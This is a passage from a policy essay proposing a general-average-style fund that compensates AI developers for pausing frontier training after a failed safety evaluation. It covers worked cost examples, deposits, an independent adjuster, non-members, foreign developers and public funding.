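Equal shares work for reactors because a company with ten reactors pays ten times as much as a company with one, but AI developers have no comparable unit. Computing power used for capabilities research might reflect the danger better than revenue does. Basing contributions on it would also make a developer pay more for expanding its research, much as the Irish levy charged processors for extra cattle. If contributions were based on revenue, a well-funded newcomer with a huge training run and nothing yet to sell would pay little. A minimum contribution based on computing power would prevent that.

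Suppose three members, Firms A, B and C, have annual AI revenue of $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. Firm A's model fails a test, and A stops a training run for 30 days. The chips cost $400 million over that period, but customer payments cover three-quarters of that, leaving $100 million. A also spends $60 million on staff and $40 million on tests for the whole group. Firm B stops work on a similar model and has $40 million in allowed costs. Firm C has nothing similar to stop.

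| $ million | Own allowed cost | Share of the total | Pays or receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 200 | 120 | Receives 80 |
| Firm B | 40 | 90 | Pays 50 |
| Firm C | 0 | 30 | Pays 30 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | |

If A had left all its chips idle and the members had to share the whole cost, B would owe $162.5 million and C $67.5 million, which exceed B's annual limit of $150 million and C's of $50 million. Finding customers for the chips therefore makes the pause cheaper and the fund easier to sustain. A still bears the loss of its lead, and $80 million would probably not persuade a company that expected that loss to run into billions.

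> **Security.** Before the agreement takes effect, each member deposits its maximum annual contribution with a bank. A new member cannot claim during its first six months. A member that leaves must still contribute to any pause declared within a year of its notice.

The deposit replaces the lien on cargo. At its rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $32.6 billion and its deposit about $163 million, close to the limit for one nuclear reactor. The waiting period addresses the problem that arose when National Airlines rejoined the pact shortly before a four-month strike. The notice period stops a member from leaving as soon as a rival's model fails a test.

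Alaga and Schuett suggest other ways to enforce a pause, including penalties tied to revenue and contracts under which cloud providers restrict a developer's access to computing power. The evaluator could also refuse to let a paused member resume until it had paid. But a member that owes a lot may never have stopped work, in which case this would not affect it. A deposit would secure payment from every member, but only up to the amount deposited.

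> **Adjustment.** The members jointly appoint an independent adjuster. They send their figures only to the adjuster, who tells each member what it owes. The adjuster's decision is binding unless an arbitrator finds a clear error.

The joint appointment and the binding decision depart from maritime practice because rivals would trust one another less than shipowners and merchants do. The rule on figures addresses the antitrust concern that competitors would learn one another's costs.

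Verified disclosures would show the adjuster roughly how a claimant used its chips, but not precisely enough to settle a bill. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic spent about $2.1 billion on computing and infrastructure in an average six-week period in early 2026. A 6 percent error on that amount would be about $124 million, more than Firm A receives in the example. The adjuster would need records of the individual jobs that stopped, not just the published totals.

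Some jobs would serve both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful work as capabilities research, because wrongly excluding it does more harm than wrongly including it. An adjuster could apply the same presumption when a claimant said its researchers had moved to safety. This would match Rule E, which puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

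> **End of payments.** Members share all allowed costs from the first 30 days of a pause and half of those from the next 60. Payments stop earlier if the evaluator finds that the model has met the conditions for resuming. A member that does not accept the evaluator's decision on resuming cannot claim.

The rate falls over time, as the airlines' guaranteed minimum did, so the claimant bears more of the cost if it works slowly. Unlike the terms Congress later set for strike payments, the clause covers the first 30 days, when nobody yet knows how serious the danger is. The evaluator decides when the model is ready, a rule modeled on Congress's arbitration condition.

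After 90 days the claimant would bear its costs alone, even if its model was still dangerous. That would pressure it to resume, and only the evaluator's refusal would prevent it from doing so. A danger that lasts longer probably requires a law or a permanent change of plan, and a fund with annual limits could not pay for either.

### Developers outside the scheme

A developer that stays out keeps the customers it gains during a pause and pays nothing. Members can do little about this themselves. Alaga and Schuett advise against retaliating against developers that don't take part, because that would increase the antitrust risk. A government could require membership, as it does for nuclear operators, and exempt companies whose models were well behind the frontier.

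Foreign developers are harder to include. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people overestimated the danger that a pause would let China catch up. They expected that pauses would be short, that chip export controls would slow Chinese companies, and that fear of the Communist Party's reaction would discourage those companies from building frontier language models. The success of Z.ai's GLM models has since undermined the last reason.

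The argument about short pauses is still reasonable. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at about four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn partly from American models and methods, so they would slow down too. If the lead shrank steadily over that year, a six-week halt would shorten it by two to four weeks.

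Chinese developers might also lose less by joining than American ones would. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a few weeks' delay could hurt a leading Chinese company less than the American leader, particularly if the agreement left room to catch up. A company with little revenue would also owe only small contributions.

Checking foreign claims is the harder problem, because an adjuster would have to trust records from data centres it might not be able to inspect. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement are not ready to deploy. A treaty to stop training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Nobody could then move chips to paying customers, so idle chips would cost far more than in the example.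 A fund would do better to start with developers in one country and leave foreign companies to a treaty.

The clause does not suit developers that publish their models' weights well. Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models. A developer that gives its weights away may also have almost no revenue to base a contribution on. When another member withdraws its model, the extra income may go instead to companies that host the free model for paying customers. A law could require those companies to contribute, but they may have had no say in how the developer trained the model. A developer of open weights could still receive payment under the clause for holding back a model it has not yet released.

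### The public's share

The public would gain far more from a successful pause than the developers would, but under the clause it pays nothing. This can prevent worthwhile pauses even if every developer joins. Suppose the 30-day pause in the example costs $240 million and is worth $150 million to the three members and $5 billion to everyone else. However the members divide the cost, together they lose $90 million. They would pause only if the public contributed more than $90 million or the law required it.

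At sea this problem hardly arises, because most of the benefit of a jettison goes to the owners of the ship and cargo.

Government money could fill the gap. A government could pay a single developer without any agreement between competitors, which would avoid much of the antitrust problem. Members also would not have to pay into a fund while companies outside it took their customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would receive incentives to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications.

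The case against public payment is that developers create the danger, so paying them to stop would reward them for taking the risk. A company might start a dangerous project partly because it expected compensation for halting it. Taxpayers could also object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to obey a safety standard that the government could impose. If a government has the power and the evidence to order a pause, an order is cheaper for the public. Payment makes more sense when the evidence is too weak for an order but strong enough that a short precautionary pause seems worth paying for.

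The public could also receive something in return. In the example, $100 million worth of Firm A's chips remain idle after it has looked for customers. A government could rent them for outside safety researchers and require the researchers to publish their results. The AI Futures Project has a similar idea for a permanent rule, under which companies would spend a minimum share of their computing power on published safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. Publication removes much of the temptation to use the chips for capabilities research, because a company's rivals could read the results too. Renting out the chips would cut the members' shared bill from $240 million to $140 million, which is less than the pause is worth to them.
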